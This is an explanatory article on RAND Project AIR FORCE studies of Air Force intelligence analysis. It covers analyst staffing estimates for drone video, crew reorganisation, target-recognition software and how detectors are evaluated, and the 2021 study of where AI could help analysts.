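# RAND Project AIR FORCE studies on AI and the future of Air Force intelligence analysis

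## The Air Force's analysis system and its shortage of analysts

RAND Project AIR FORCE (PAF) is the division of RAND, an American nonprofit research institution, that serves as the US Air Force's federally funded research and development centre for studies and analyses. Since about 2010 it has studied the problem that the service's aircraft and drones collect more video, photographs and intercepted signals than its intelligence analysts can watch or read. PAF's researchers have examined how much of that work software, including artificial intelligence (AI), could take over, and how this would affect the analysts. Intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR) is the military term for collecting information through sensors and people and turning it into something a commander can use.

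### Who pays for the studies

A federally funded research and development centre is a private organisation that does research for the government over the long term. RAND runs four, one for the Department of Homeland Security and three for the Pentagon. PAF serves the Department of the Air Force (DAF), which contains the Air Force and the Space Force. According to RAND, PAF is the department's only such centre devoted entirely to studies and analyses.

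PAF's money comes from a separate line under its own name in the Air Force's research budget, listed in the service's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2017). In September 2021 the Pentagon awarded RAND a sole-source contract of about $347 million for work through March 2027, according to an announcement reproduced by HigherGov, a database of government contracts.

Individual studies also have sponsors inside the service. The Air Force's deputy chief of staff for ISR and four other senior ISR officials sponsored *The Future of Air Force Motion Imagery Exploitation*, a 2012 RAND report by Lance Menthe, Amado Cordova and three colleagues. A U.S. Air Force budget document justifies the spending on the grounds that PAF is independent and "free from parochial influences". That may well be true of PAF's conclusions, but many of the 2012 report's figures on staffing and future sensors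 came from the Air Force's own briefings.

RAND keeps some of this work, including draft reports, informal papers and uncleared project information, on a portal that only DAF personnel can access. The 2012 report repeatedly cites a companion study of new tools for analysts, which was an unpublished draft.

### One video feed, from aircraft to ground unit

Processing, exploitation and dissemination (PED) is the military's term for what happens to data after a sensor collects it. Processing makes the data usable, exploitation is the analysis, and dissemination delivers the result to those who need it. The 2012 report describes how PED worked for drone video at the time.

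The Predator and the Reaper were the Air Force's two main video drones of the period. When one flew over Afghanistan, a pilot and a sensor operator controlled the aircraft and its camera from a ground station in the United States, often at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada. They pointed the camera where the "customer", usually the commander of a ground unit, wanted it. The camera produced full-motion video, which is aerial video at television-like frame rates, in this case 30 frames a second. Its nickname was the "soda straw" because it covered only tens or hundreds of square metres of ground.

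Satellite and fibre-optic links carried the picture to an analysis site that might be on another continent, where a small crew analysed it as it came in. One imagery analyst watched the screen continuously. A second crew member communicated with the pilot, the sensor operator and the ground unit, and a supervisor oversaw them both. Official standards called for a crew of seven, but the larger sites typically used three or four.

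Analysts communicated mostly by typing, commonly in a dozen chat rooms at once. If the watcher saw a man digging beside a road, for example, a colleague would type that into the chat room the ground unit was reading. These messages, sent within seconds of the event, were the crew's main product. An editor also compiled a written report with screenshots, largely as a record of what the crew had already told the unit. At one site, the RAND team saw an analyst hand the editor a sketch on a sticky note to show which screenshots to use. Supervisors then checked the products before they reached the customer. In an Air University article, Giannetti suggested software that could take over some of the checking and typing.

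Other intelligence organisations generally received the reports but not the video, so they had little chance to search the footage for details that had seemed unimportant to the crew at the time. They also had little chance to learn from the absence of events, which incident reports seldom cover.

### The network and the wing that runs it

These analysis sites belong to the Air Force Distributed Common Ground System (AF DCGS), the worldwide network of ground sites, staff and software that does most of the Air Force's PED. The service classes it as a weapon system. Air Combat Command's fact sheet *Air Force Distributed Common Ground System* (2025) traces the system back to 27 transportable shelters at Langley Air Force Base, Virginia, in 1992. Sites in California and South Korea followed in 1994, then Germany in 2003 and Hawaii in 2004. By 2012 the network had a dozen or so main sites, some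 of them run by Air National Guard and reserve units. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported more than 700 personnel at the Langley site.

The 480th ISR Wing, headquartered at Langley, is the lead wing and is responsible for operations worldwide. It started with intelligence groups in Virginia and California and later added those in Hawaii, Germany and South Korea, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. In the system RAND studied, a tasking order divided the work among the sites in advance, and they passed jobs to one another when the weather turned bad or equipment failed.

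Breaking Defense's *Some 'Quick Wins,' But Air Force Struggles With AI*, from March 2021, describes the Air Force's older analysis software as a patchwork of programs for processing data from particular aircraft. The Air Force had just given Raytheon a five-year, $178 million contract to help move the system to an open architecture, which makes it easier to add new components.

### The staffing arithmetic of 2012

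Air Force planners measured the demand for drone video in combat air patrols (CAPs). For drones, a CAP is the capability to keep one aircraft watching an area around the clock, which takes several aircraft. The 2012 report gives a maximum of 192 airmen for one Predator or Reaper CAP. The Pentagon was then planning for 65 CAPs, so the right-hand column below multiplies the report's figures by 65.

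| Staff | One patrol | 65 patrols at the same rate |
|---|---|---|
| Flying the mission remotely | 49 | 3,185 |
| Launching, landing and maintaining the aircraft | 59 | 3,835 |
| PED, all staff | 84 | 5,460 |
| of whom video analysts | 30 | 1,950 |
| of whom signals analysts | 23 | 1,495 |
| of whom maintenance and other support | 31 | 2,015 |
| **Total** | **192** | **12,480** |

Keeping a crew of seven at one video screen every hour of the year takes roughly thirty analysts, allowing for shifts, leave and illness. The totals for 65 patrols are upper limits, because crews at the same base can share maintenance and support staff. They were also achievable, since the Air Force estimated that about 4,750 PED personnel were already working on drones in fiscal 2011.

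A new kind of sensor could require many more analysts. Wide-area motion imagery covers a district at a time, at a lower frame rate than full-motion video. The Air Force's first such system, Gorgon Stare, filmed several square kilometres at two frames a second and could send out ten or more separate views, each covering about as much area as an ordinary drone camera. The next system, ARGUS, had a 1.8-gigapixel camera and could supply 65 views from one aircraft. If every view needs its own 30 analysts, a Gorgon Stare patrol needs at least 300 and an ARGUS patrol needs 1,950, as many video analysts as all 65 ordinary patrols together.

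### Where the 100,000 analysts came from

The Air Force projected that the number of views would rise from fewer than 60 to nearly 4,000 by 2015. At 30 analysts per view, the RAND team calculated that 3,900 views would require 117,000 people, about a third of the active-duty Air Force, for video alone.

The report does this multiplication only to reject it, calling it naive and its result a fictitious "scare number". The result holds only if each view from a wide-area sensor needs the same crew as a whole drone, which the report says the Air Force had yet to settle. It also assumes that someone watches every view live, that software does none of the watching, and that crews are at their full official size. With the smaller crews that sites actually used, the total falls by about half, which was still far more than the Air Force could staff. The report proposed reorganising the crews around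 areas of operation.

Later accounts of RAND's estimate left out most of this detail. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Let the Machine do it*, Lt. Gen. Larry James, then deputy chief of staff for ISR, says a RAND study found that by 2016 the service would need more than 100,000 analysts to process all the information from its ISR platforms. In the magazine's *Focusing ISR* (2013), James gives the same figure for about 2015 and compares it with the some 6,000 analysts then working across AF DCGS. The article also gives the figure as 110,000 *new* people. RAND's figure was for the total number of analysts, and it covered only video.

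The 2012 report is almost certainly the source, although neither article gives the study's title. According to the second article, James's predecessor, Lt. Gen. David Deptula, requested the study, and Deptula is listed first among the sponsors thanked in the report.

The Air Force was short of analysts, but the figure of 117,000 did not measure the shortage. RAND had multiplied a forecast of camera views by 30 analysts per patrol, and had warned against the product. Both numbers came from the Air Force, which then quoted the product as RAND's finding. Air Force Magazine's *Will the Air Force Drown in Data?* (2012) reprinted RAND's charts of patrols and camera views and credited the data to Deptula and the Air Force's drone task force, which were also the sources RAND's report gave for the 30 analysts per patrol. The forecast of views looked doubtful by 2013, when *Focusing ISR* reported that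 only a few Reapers carried Gorgon Stare and that some of its funding was on hold.

### How the system is organised in 2026

All these numbers are based on the Air Force's former practice of assigning a fixed crew to each aircraft. The Air Force began replacing that practice in 2019 and finished in 2025, according to Carriere in *AF DCGS AET shift provides tailored analysis to Air Components*. Analysts now work in analysis and exploitation teams. Each team is assigned a problem instead of an aircraft and looks for the answer in whatever data it can find, including satellite data.

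In the article, Lt. Col. Paul Stump, a staff officer at Air Combat Command, says that under the old system an analyst on a Reaper crew had to report on the Reaper's data even when a public source already held the answer. The service also judged analysts' work by the number of products they turned out, and Stump says that products that had taken hours often went unused. The article is the Air Force's account of its own reform and includes no measurements of whether the teams do better.

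According to the 2025 fact sheet, larger sites can lead operations and handle several kinds of intelligence, while a second type of site deals mainly with signals intelligence. Each site has a home region but can take on work elsewhere, and an operations centre coordinates the network from day to day. The Air Force is still investing in the system. Camden (2026), in *Air Force Issues RFI for DCGS Sensor Trainer Platform*, reported in August that the service was looking for a contractor to build a simulator of many kinds of sensor feed for training AF DCGS operators. Neither the fact sheet nor Carriere's article gives a headcount, so the 2012 staffing ratios cannot serve as a guide to the present system.

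### The kinds of software in question

James wanted machines to handle the large volume of video: "We have to let the machine do all that." This would require automated target recognition, software that finds and labels military objects in sensor data. In 2012, the RAND team thought the technology was promising but not yet ready for the job.

Developers can build such software with machine learning, fitting a program to examples instead of writing its rules by hand. To make a program that finds trucks, they might collect thousands of aerial images in which people have marked the trucks, then adjust the program until its marks match those people's. But the program may fail on anything its examples did not cover, such as a truck under snow.

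An expert system is an older form of AI that applies rules taken from human experts. CNA, another American research organisation, places them in a 1980s wave of AI research, and Defense Media Network gives tax-preparation software as an example still in use. People can read the rules to see why the program reached its answer, but someone has to write them all. In the PAF study *Improving Sense-Making with Artificial Intelligence*, Warren, Menthe and colleagues (2025) find that expert systems can still play an important role.

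In human-machine teaming, software does some steps of a task and a person does, checks or directs the others. In *Motion Imagery Processing and Exploitation (MIPE)* (2013), Cordova, Millard and colleagues recommended a simple form of this, in which software picks out the significant video frames for an analyst to look at. PAF's researchers have generally preferred this approach to James's version. In *Technology Innovation and the Future of Air Force Intelligence Analysis* (2021), Menthe, Goldfeld and colleagues found that analysts were too busy with routine tasks to do strategic work, and concluded that AI would help only alongside people with the right skills and training.

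By then AF DCGS was already using some AI. At the conference Breaking Defense covered in March 2021, Jean-Charles Ledé of the Air Force Research Laboratory said one AI system had raised analysts' "data production" tenfold. He said a single cell of analysts using it had produced more in three months than the rest of the Air Force had in a year. Both figures measure output, the same measure the Air Force was using when, according to Stump, much of what analysts produced went unused.

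## Studies of drone video and target recognition, 2012 to 2020

RAND's 2012 report on drone video dealt with how analysts organise their work, while its companion study covered new tools. The researchers looked for ideas in closed-circuit television (CCTV) surveillance and reality television, two industries that watch large amounts of live video.

### One analyst, one screen

A CCTV operator usually watches several screens at once, while an Air Force imagery analyst watches one. If each analyst could watch four, the Air Force would need far fewer analysts. The RAND team looked for evidence that this would work but found few rigorous studies. The main ones came from Britain in the early 1970s, after the Home Office put cameras in prisons following a series of escapes.

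A. H. Tickner and colleagues showed people staged prison footage and asked them to press a button whenever they saw something suspicious, such as a prisoner running or lingering by an outer wall. Viewers with one screen caught every incident. Those with four or nine screens caught 83 to 84%, and those with sixteen caught 64% or fewer. Viewers also tired, and in one part of the experiments detection fell from 71% to 62% when they watched for a second hour.

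The RAND team concluded that the Air Force should keep one analyst on every picture that needs live watching. That seems right, though analysts watching a single screen would probably not get a perfect score in real operations, where a drone crew may wait all day for one incident. The conclusion ruled out the simplest way to save staff, having one analyst watch several live pictures, so any savings would have to come from deciding which pictures needed live watching.

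### The television control room

To study reality television, the team interviewed people in the industry and visited a working set. A typical crew runs 12 to 16 cameras around the clock, about the load of one Air Force analysis site. A director watches all the video on one wall and sends camera operators to whatever is happening. The crew talks over headsets. Other crew members type notes on events as they occur, and software attaches the notes to the matching video so that editors can later search the notes instead of watching everything again. The television professionals found it hard to believe that the Air Force did not work this way.

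Three of the report's four recommendations follow from these practices:

- Crews should sit facing a shared display of all the video they are analysing, along with any other intelligence that has a location, such as radar tracks.
- The Air Force should build a searchable database of video and still images, with the chat messages linked to the moments they describe.
- Crews should use a standard vocabulary in chat and give each ground unit a single point of contact. Analysts should have the option of headsets that turn speech into text, so that they can report without looking away from the screen.

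The researchers did not recommend that crews switch from chat to radio, partly because chat shows clearly who is talking to whom. They also acknowledged that the comparison with television was limited, because a television crew knows the people on screen and often the rough plot, and can fix a missed moment in editing. The case for the control room rested on its popularity in television, since nobody had measured whether it improved intelligence analysis. The researchers suggested trying it first at the Air Force's experimental analysis site.

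### Crews for areas instead of aircraft

The fourth recommendation was a larger change, which the report calls "area-centric" operations. The RAND team proposed replacing the crew for each drone with a crew for each area of operations, which would handle all the video from that area. This "area crew" would do only the work that had to happen within seconds or minutes. All other work, including written reports, would go to a pool of analysts at the same site, and the area crew could call people in from the pool when it got busy.

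A supervisor modelled on a television director would run the area crew. This person would look for chances to point one sensor at something another had found, and ask the authorities in charge of the aircraft to redirect them. The supervisor would also do triage, the report's term for choosing which footage analysts must watch live and which they could record and review later, mostly in fast-forward.

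The report illustrates the idea with an invented day in a Baghdad neighbourhood, loosely based on operations in 2006. The crew starts with five people: an imagery analyst, a communicator who deals with the ground unit, an analyst who brings in other kinds of intelligence, the operations supervisor, and a second supervisor who manages staffing. The report gives the crew totals for midnight, noon and the end of the day. The other totals in the table are calculated from its account of who joins and leaves.

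| Time | Event | Crew |
|---|---|---|
| 00:00 | A Reaper begins watching the area | 5 |
| 04:00 | Radar on a Global Hawk, a high-altitude drone, begins watching for river crossings | 6 |
| 06:00 | Troops set up a patrol base and might be ambushed | 7 |
| 07:00 | The base is in place | 6 |
| 10:00 | Troops start clearing a road of bombs, watched by a second Reaper with Gorgon Stare | 8 |
| 12:00 | Work starts on a second road | 10 |
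| 13:00 | The radar picks up a vehicle near the river, and a patrol investigates | 12 |
| 14:00 | The river patrol ends | 10 |
| 16:00 | The Global Hawk leaves | 9 |
| 16:30 | A unit reports mortar fire, and two patrols go after the launcher | up to 14 |
| 18:00 | Both roads are clear | 5 |

The main advantage appears at 13:00, when the supervisor suggests that the first Reaper leave the patrol base to follow the river patrol and that the ordinary camera on the second Reaper cover the base. The analyst who has been watching the base all day keeps watching it through the second Reaper's camera. If each aircraft had its own crew, someone new to the scene would have had to take over.

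It is less clear whether the plan saves staff. The crew in the table averages about seven people over the day, half its peak. But as the authors point out, the nine extra people needed at the peak must already be on duty, so the site's total staffing hardly changes, though those nine can do other work until they are needed. A pool would save more staff if several areas shared it and had their emergencies at different times, but the authors expected most sites to cover only one area at the activity levels of the time.

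The scenario also assumes that the whole Gorgon Stare picture can reach the analysis site, which was not feasible in 2012. The researchers expected modest effects at first and recommended trying the scheme in an exercise. The analysis and exploitation teams that the Air Force introduced from 2019 are likewise not assigned to particular aircraft, though the service assigns them problems instead of areas.

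### Software that picks out the frames

Cordova and colleagues covered the technical side in a 2013 report, written by four of the five people who wrote the unpublished companion study. The report examines motion imagery processing and exploitation (MIPE) systems, which they define as tools that help analysts with live or stored video. These tools perform tasks at three levels of difficulty. The first is detecting, identifying and tracking objects such as people and vehicles. The second is identifying activities, such as digging beside a road. The third is helping to establish relationships, for example that the same truck has visited a house before each of several attacks.

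The authors examined what video analysts needed, identified capabilities that could help, and assessed how close the technology was to being ready. They advised letting software pick out the significant frames. This is a form of the triage proposed in 2012, with a program making the first selection. Background subtraction was one tool they thought the Air Force could use in the near term.

Background subtraction works because most of a scene stays the same from one moment to the next. A digital image is a grid of numbers, one or more for each pixel, and the simplest method subtracts each frame from the one before it. The result is close to zero except where something has changed, such as a patch of road that a truck has moved onto. The program flags the frame if enough neighbouring pixels have changed by more than a set amount. A drone's camera also moves, so the software must first line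 up the frames.

Tech Briefs' *Method for Tracking Moving Targets* explains that simple background subtraction tends to raise false alarms, because camera shake and changes in brightness or contrast also alter the pixels. It also works poorly on targets that move slowly relative to their size. Some programs instead compare each frame with an average of several earlier ones. This steadies the background, but a moving object leaves a faint trail in the average, which can set off new false alarms. Background subtraction can spare an analyst from watching hours of empty road, but someone still has to check what it flags.

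Cordova and colleagues also advised the Air Force to concentrate on specific targets and environments, and to invest in systems that draw on many sources of information. The history of automated target recognition supports the advice to specialise. According to the Special Competitive Studies Project's *Sensing the Threat 2026* (2026), the target recognition software of the 1980s and 1990s brought small gains but remained sensitive to weather, lighting and terrain. A program that finds trucks on desert roads has to work in fewer conditions than one that finds any vehicle anywhere.

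### Training on artificial images

By 2020, developers usually built such programs with machine learning, and getting the marked images it requires had become a bottleneck. Images of military targets are hard to get, since an adversary's newest vehicle may appear in only a handful of photographs. In RAND's *Operationally Relevant Artificial Training for Machine Learning* (2020), Menthe, who co-wrote both drone-video reports, and other RAND researchers explored whether developers could train object detectors on realistic, high-resolution artificial images instead of collecting real ones.

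Computer-generated training images come with correct labels because the software sets each vehicle's position. Developers can also vary the angle, light and surroundings as they like. But a detector trained on these images may learn to recognise features that real photographs lack, so a fair test has to use real images, however good the artificial ones look.

Other researchers were working on the same problem. *RarePlanes* (2020) introduced a public collection of real and artificial satellite images of aircraft, built to measure how much the artificial images help train detectors. In *Training Rare Object Detection in Satellite Imagery With Synthetic GAN* (2021), researchers used a generative adversarial network, a type of image-generating software, to give artificial satellite images the haze and distortion of real ones. The images looked more realistic, but training on them made no significant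 difference to the detector's performance.

Later work made more targeted use of artificial images. *Improving Object Detection by Modifying Synthetic Data with Explainable AI* (2024) dealt with detecting vehicles in infrared images from angles missing from the real training data. The study used explainable AI, a set of techniques for showing what a program's answers depend on, to decide how to change the artificial images, which improved detection. Military researchers still considered artificial data promising in 2025, but it had not ended the shortage of training data. Vasankari argued in *War Machine Learning* (April 2026) that data remained the main constraint on military AI.

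### What a detector's score means for analysts

Detectors are hard to judge, however they are trained. Suppose, for example, that analysts have 1,000,000 frames of video, 1,000 of which show a target. A detector catches 95% of the frames with targets and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

| | Frames with a target | Frames without | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 950 | 9,990 | 10,940 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 989,010 | 989,060 |
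| **Total** | **1,000** | **999,000** | **1,000,000** |

The analysts now check 10,940 frames instead of a million, a reduction of almost 99%. But only about one in twelve flagged frames shows a target, because empty frames are so common that the 1% flagged by mistake far outnumber the targets. The detector also misses 50 frames with targets, and the analysts can't tell, because they look only at flagged frames.

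Counting a detector's misses requires running it on video in which people have already marked every target. Cordova and colleagues (RAND, 2013) recommended this kind of test, with standard measures and "truthed" data (data with known answers), and devoted a chapter of their report to testing and evaluation. Standard tests also let the Air Force compare rival products. Without them, one company could report results on clear desert footage and another on footage of a cloudy city, and the Air Force would learn little from comparing the two scores.

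The choice of measure also matters. The detector in the example classifies 99.0% of frames correctly, but a useless program that never flags anything would score 99.9%, because 999,000 of the million frames are empty.

Ish, Ettinger and Ferris (2021) addressed this problem in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Intelligence Analysis*, a report from another RAND division. They built a simple mathematical model of systems that direct analysts to useful information and let them skip the rest. They found that a system's value depends partly on how an organisation uses it, including the resources it devotes to the mission beyond building the system. They therefore advised choosing the measures before building a system, based on its likely effect on the mission.

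In the invented example, suppose the analysts have time to check only 5,470 frames, half of those the original detector flagged. If they pick at random, they will find about 475 of the targets. A more cautious detector might catch only 80% of the targets but wrongly flag just 0.2% of the empty frames. It would flag 2,798 frames, and the analysts could check them all and find 800 targets. With twice as many analysts, the original detector would be better, because they could check every frame it flagged and find 950. To decide which detector to buy, the Air Force would need to know how many analysts it will have as well as how each detector scored in the laboratory.

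Ish and colleagues also recommended evaluating and retuning systems regularly after deployment, because operating conditions keep changing. If the enemy started covering its vehicles with netting, for example, the original detector's catch rate might fall from 95% to 70%, so that it missed 300 targets instead of 50. The number of flagged frames would drop only from 10,940 to 10,690, about 2%, which the analysts would hardly notice. Only a new test on recent video with known answers would reveal the problem. To plan for such decline, Steier, Van Hegewald and colleagues (2024), working with cybersecurity data in *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters*, recommended tests that estimate how fast a system's training data goes out of date, and so how long the system is likely to last before it needs complete retraining.

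## The 2021 study of AI for Air Force analysts

In 2021 PAF published a study of where AI could help analysts across AF DCGS. It covered their whole job, including the one step that target detectors handle, and followed a 2016 study of whether the analysts were ready for the wars the Air Force expected to face next.

### Analysts shaped by one kind of war

By 2015, nearly three-quarters of active-duty airmen had joined after the September 11 attacks. Many had little experience with anything but irregular warfare, which includes counterinsurgency and counterterrorism. Lt. Gen. Robert Otto, then the deputy chief of staff for ISR, asked PAF what the service could learn from past operations and what new problems its analysts would face.

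In *Leveraging the Past to Prepare for the Future of Air Force* (2016), Alkire, Tingstad and colleagues drew on a survey of Air Force intelligence personnel, discussions with specialists and earlier writing on the subject. They formed hypotheses from some of these sources and tested them on others. They also worked through the Pentagon's planning scenarios for future wars to see what analysis each operation would need.

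The 2011 air campaign in Libya had already worried the Air Force. The mission changed quickly from evacuating civilians to enforcing a no-fly zone, and then to protecting civilians inside the country. Maj. Gen. Margaret Woodward, who commanded the air component, later called the operation a great success but warned that parts of it should serve as a wake-up call. According to an earlier account that Alkire and colleagues cite, intelligence agencies had not prepared enough information on targets beforehand, and approval to use ISR aircraft, including some with full-motion video, came too late. Communication barriers also made it harder for American forces to share intelligence with NATO allies.

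The missing target information was the problem analysts could have done the most to fix. Choosing targets in Libya required background knowledge, such as how a national army deploys its missiles, that analysts had little need for when watching an Afghan road for men with shovels. Alkire and colleagues found that, across past operations, analysts often lacked the knowledge to put information in context outside irregular warfare. The Air Force had also not clearly defined who would do which analysis once a major war began, or practised that division of work.

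The RAND researchers advised the Air Force to run exercises in which analysts practise for other kinds of war. They recommended investing more in software for single kinds of intelligence, such as imagery or intercepted signals, and having users drive the development of software that combines several kinds. They also described a move from "as-collected" to "on-demand" exploitation, in which analysts would examine data when they needed it to answer a question instead of working through it as it arrived.

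### What the Air Force asked in 2021

The Air Force's headquarters intelligence staff, A2, asked PAF how new tools, including AI, could help AF DCGS keep up with the growing demand for analysis. Menthe and colleagues published their answer in two volumes in January 2021. Tingstad and Cordova, who had worked on the 2016 study, were on the team. Volume 1 presents the findings and recommendations in 46 pages. Volume 2 is a technical companion for specialists, with a primer on AI and case studies of analytic problems in past operations.

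Menthe and colleagues assessed AF DCGS's existing tools and processes and surveyed the state of the art in AI. They also examined how organisations encourage innovation and adopt new tools, since a program that works well in a laboratory may never reach the people it could help.

Menthe and colleagues begin their diagnosis with the need to exploit all collections, which means that analysts have to process whatever the sensors bring in. If a drone films a quiet road for twenty hours, someone has to spend twenty hours on the footage. That leaves less time for larger questions, such as how a rival would disperse its missile forces in a war. The researchers thought the Air Force needed more of this strategic analysis to deal with the threats described in the Pentagon's 2018 National Defense Strategy, which gave priority to competition with China and Russia.

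The researchers also found that existing tools and databases made it hard for analysts to get the information they needed. An analyst who can't find last month's report on a missile site may repeat the work or, worse, go without the information.

A 2026 strike on a school shows how serious this kind of failure can be, although it involved the military's joint targeting databases and not AF DCGS. The military missed a note identifying one of the targets as a school, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises Los Angeles Times reporting. Some targeting experts hope that software could compare target lists with public services such as Google Maps and flag anomalies for people to review. Such a check would use existing information and need no new sensor.

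### Four aims for the system

Menthe and colleagues looked for technology that could make AF DCGS more effective, efficient and agile, and better at using its people's skills. To see how these aims differ, suppose a commander wants to know whether an enemy air-defence unit is about to move.

Software could search months of images for the unit's vehicles, count them on each date and find earlier reports on the unit. An analyst would then judge whether the pattern pointed to a real move, an exercise or a deception, and decide what to tell the commander. The system is more effective if the commander gets a better answer in time to use it, and more efficient if the answer takes fewer hours of work. It makes better use of its people if an air-defence specialist spends the day on that judgement instead of counting trucks. It is more agile if the same team can take on a different problem next week,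 perhaps in another region.

These aims can conflict. A detector built for one unit's vehicles may count them very well, but its developers might have to retrain it before it could help in another region. Following the 2013 advice to build video tools for specific targets and environments therefore reduces agility. An efficient system can also be ineffective if it quickly produces reports that nobody needs.

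### Where the saved time goes

The 2021 study's central claim is that the right technology, used by the right people, can free AF DCGS from routine work to do more of what commanders need. Whether this happens depends on how the Air Force uses the time that software saves.

Suppose an analyst works ten hours a day and spends eight of them on routine work. The table shows what happens if new software halves the time needed for each hour of sensor data.

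| Situation | Hours of routine work | Hours for harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| No new software | 8 | 2 |
| New software | 4 | 6 |
| New software, twice as much data | 8 | 2 |
| New software, twice as much data, but analysts may skip half of it | 4 | 6 |

In the third row, the analyst is back where she started because the amount of data has doubled and she still has to exploit all of it. This is a realistic risk, since the amount of data the Air Force collected had been growing for two decades when Menthe and colleagues wrote. If it keeps growing, software alone gives analysts only a temporary gain. The fourth row differs from the third only in the rule about what analysts must examine. The analysis and exploitation teams introduced from 2019 are one way to change that rule, because they can choose which data to examine.

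### The first machine learning in AF DCGS

The Air Force had begun to automate some routine work by the time the study came out. Welsh's *Using AI to improve intelligence gathering* describes real time analytics (RTA), a platform that hosts machine-learning programs and connects them to the analysts' systems. The analysts who would use it chose full-motion video as the first application.

The Air Force took three and a half years to get the project ready for initial operational use. A small team began a three-month study in August 2016 to see what was possible, and in November it showed operators a sample of the technology. The Air Force funded the project in March 2017, but the team did not install the first version for AF DCGS until October 2019. Will Roper, the service's acquisition chief, announced in February 2020 that it was ready.

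The developers checked every three months what users had asked for and whether they could supply it. They also planned to bring in new vendors regularly and to look at audio, chat and text after video. Steven Wert, the official in charge of the Air Force's digital programmes, called RTA the beginning of using machine learning "to free our Airmen from some of the repetitive tasks". Welsh's article is weak evidence for the central claim, though, because it is the service's own account and gives no figures for how much time analysts saved or how they used that time.

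The tenfold rise in output that Jean-Charles Ledé reported in 2021 suggests that software can speed up the work, but it is little evidence that analysts moved on to harder questions. A strategic assessment takes much longer than a routine report, so a team that had switched to strategic assessments would probably have produced fewer products. The rise seems closer to the third row of the table, in which analysts use the saved time to process more data.

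The success had not spread, either. Breaking Defense reported Ledé's complaint that the Air Force had no way to get from "one-by-one, quick wins" to tools available everywhere. *Honchoing AI in the Air Force*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), likewise argues that the service's success will depend less on isolated breakthroughs than on how well it spreads AI through the force. Menthe and colleagues therefore had good reason to study how organisations adopt tools as well as what the tools can do.

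The Air Force also had no way to tell whether faster analysis helped. In 2015 Otto told a conference that the service had judged its drone operations by flight hours since 2001. He said of whether the work was effective, "Nobody can tell us that answer", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. A fair test of the central claim would involve recording how analysts spend their hours before and after a new tool arrives, preferably at some sites that have it and some that don't, and asking commanders whether the answers they received had improved.

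### From sorting video to choosing targets

In September 2021 the secretary of the Air Force, Frank Kendall, said the service had that year used AI for the first time in a "live operational kill chain" involving AF DCGS and an air operations centre, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI Algorithms Deployed in Kill Chain Target Recognition*. A kill chain is the series of steps from detecting a target to assessing the damage after an attack.

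Recognizing targets faster may not shorten the chain by much. In the 960th Cyberspace Wing's *Winning The Counterland Battle By Enabling Sensor-to-shooter Automation*, an intelligence specialist with the call sign "Bomb" examined data from dozens of missions in large exercises. He found that the individual aircraft and other systems rarely failed at their own part of the job, but passing information between them took too long to keep up with the enemy. Where that is the bottleneck, a program that finds the target a minute sooner may only add a minute to the wait for the next step.

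Errors can also take up the time that automation saves analysts. Later in 2021 Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson, the Air Force's assistant deputy chief of staff for ISR, described a test of an experimental target recognition program. It worked well under perfect conditions but performed much worse after a subtle change. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports that the program's estimate of its success rate was 90%, while the actual rate was about 25%.

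The gap between those numbers matters more than the low score. An analyst who trusted the program's estimate of its own accuracy would expect about 100 errors in 1,000 identifications, but there would be about 750. She could catch them by checking all 1,000, but then the program would save her little or no time. The failure shows why the Air Force needs to know how reliable a tool is before it lets analysts stop checking, though one experimental program in 2021 is no guide to how often current detectors fail.

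### The skills that software leaves to people

Menthe and colleagues say the value of AI depends on proper implementation and on analysts with the right skills and training. This is partly because someone has to notice when a program is wrong, as in Simpson's test, and partly because free time is of little use to an analyst who doesn't know the subject.

In *The Air Force Learning System and Intelligence Missions*, Freeman (2021) recalls overhearing two Air Force signals analysts spend most of an hour debating whether a jet bomber was training to use rockets or bombs. Freeman points out that bombers drop bombs. He describes the analysts as bright and hard-working, and blames their lack of context about the aircraft they were studying. This is only an anecdote, but it fits what Alkire and colleagues found about analysts' knowledge outside irregular warfare, and it shows a problem that more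 time would not have helped much.

The title "analyst" can also be misleading. Alkire and colleagues used the Air Force's definition of intelligence analysis, "a cognitive activity—both art and science", which turns collected information into knowledge that helps commanders decide. They noted that some jobs in AF DCGS are not analysis by that definition. Someone who has spent three years watching video and typing what appears on it may have the title of analyst without having done much analysis. If software takes over the watching, the Air Force has to train that person for a different job, not just give them more time for the rest of their current one.

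The 2016 study is specific about what such training could include:

- a professional development programme that covers analysts in several Air Force specialties
- travelling courses on intelligence about space and cyberspace, and a refresher course in analysis
- changes to the existing course in critical thinking
- mentoring, and a higher priority for some postings to other intelligence organisations

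Alkire and colleagues also found that the Air Force had trouble balancing the development of expertise with military career milestones. An officer who stays with one subject long enough to master it may miss the varied postings that lead to promotion. Keeping technical specialists is harder still. Otto said in 2015 that the Air Force could not compete with private companies for many people skilled in data science, and asked whether it needed such talent in its own ranks or could draw on the commercial sector. If automation takes over routine work, analysts may also lose the skill to check it.

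Even skilled analysts with excellent software could not have solved all the problems in Libya. With more time before the crisis, they might have prepared better information on targets, and software could have helped them search old images and reports. But commanders and officials were responsible for the late approval of ISR aircraft, and the barriers to sharing intelligence with NATO allies were at least partly outside the analysts' control.

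### Two officials' accounts from November 2026

Five years later, military officials were making a similar distinction between routine work and analysis. *Where AI is — and isn’t — accelerating military missions today* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a November panel with Paul Damchik, a senior technical adviser in Army intelligence, and Keith Hardiman, the Air Force's deputy chief information officer.

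Damchik said automated target recognition had "really earned its place in our ecosystem" and had taken a huge burden off human analysts. He was much less impressed by promises of automated analysis, which he said "doesn't exist today" in the intelligence community. He thought AI could speed up research and database searches but couldn't yet replace the analyst's judgement, because analysis is an art as well as a science.

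His praise for target recognition supports the first half of the 2021 study's claim, that software can take over routine work. He did not describe what the analysts now do instead, so the second half remains open. He was speaking about the Army and the wider intelligence community, and Mitchell's article includes no measurements of either kind of system. The remark about automated analysis is one official's account of what intelligence organisations use, and it does not establish what current AI models could do if those organisations gave them the data and the task.

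Hardiman called AI an aid to people and "not a replacement". He said the Air Force had found it most useful for taking staff off "non-value activities" so they could concentrate on work that needs a person. This is close to the 2021 study's argument, but his examples came from human resources and logistics, where the work and the consequences of a mistake are very different from those in intelligence analysis.

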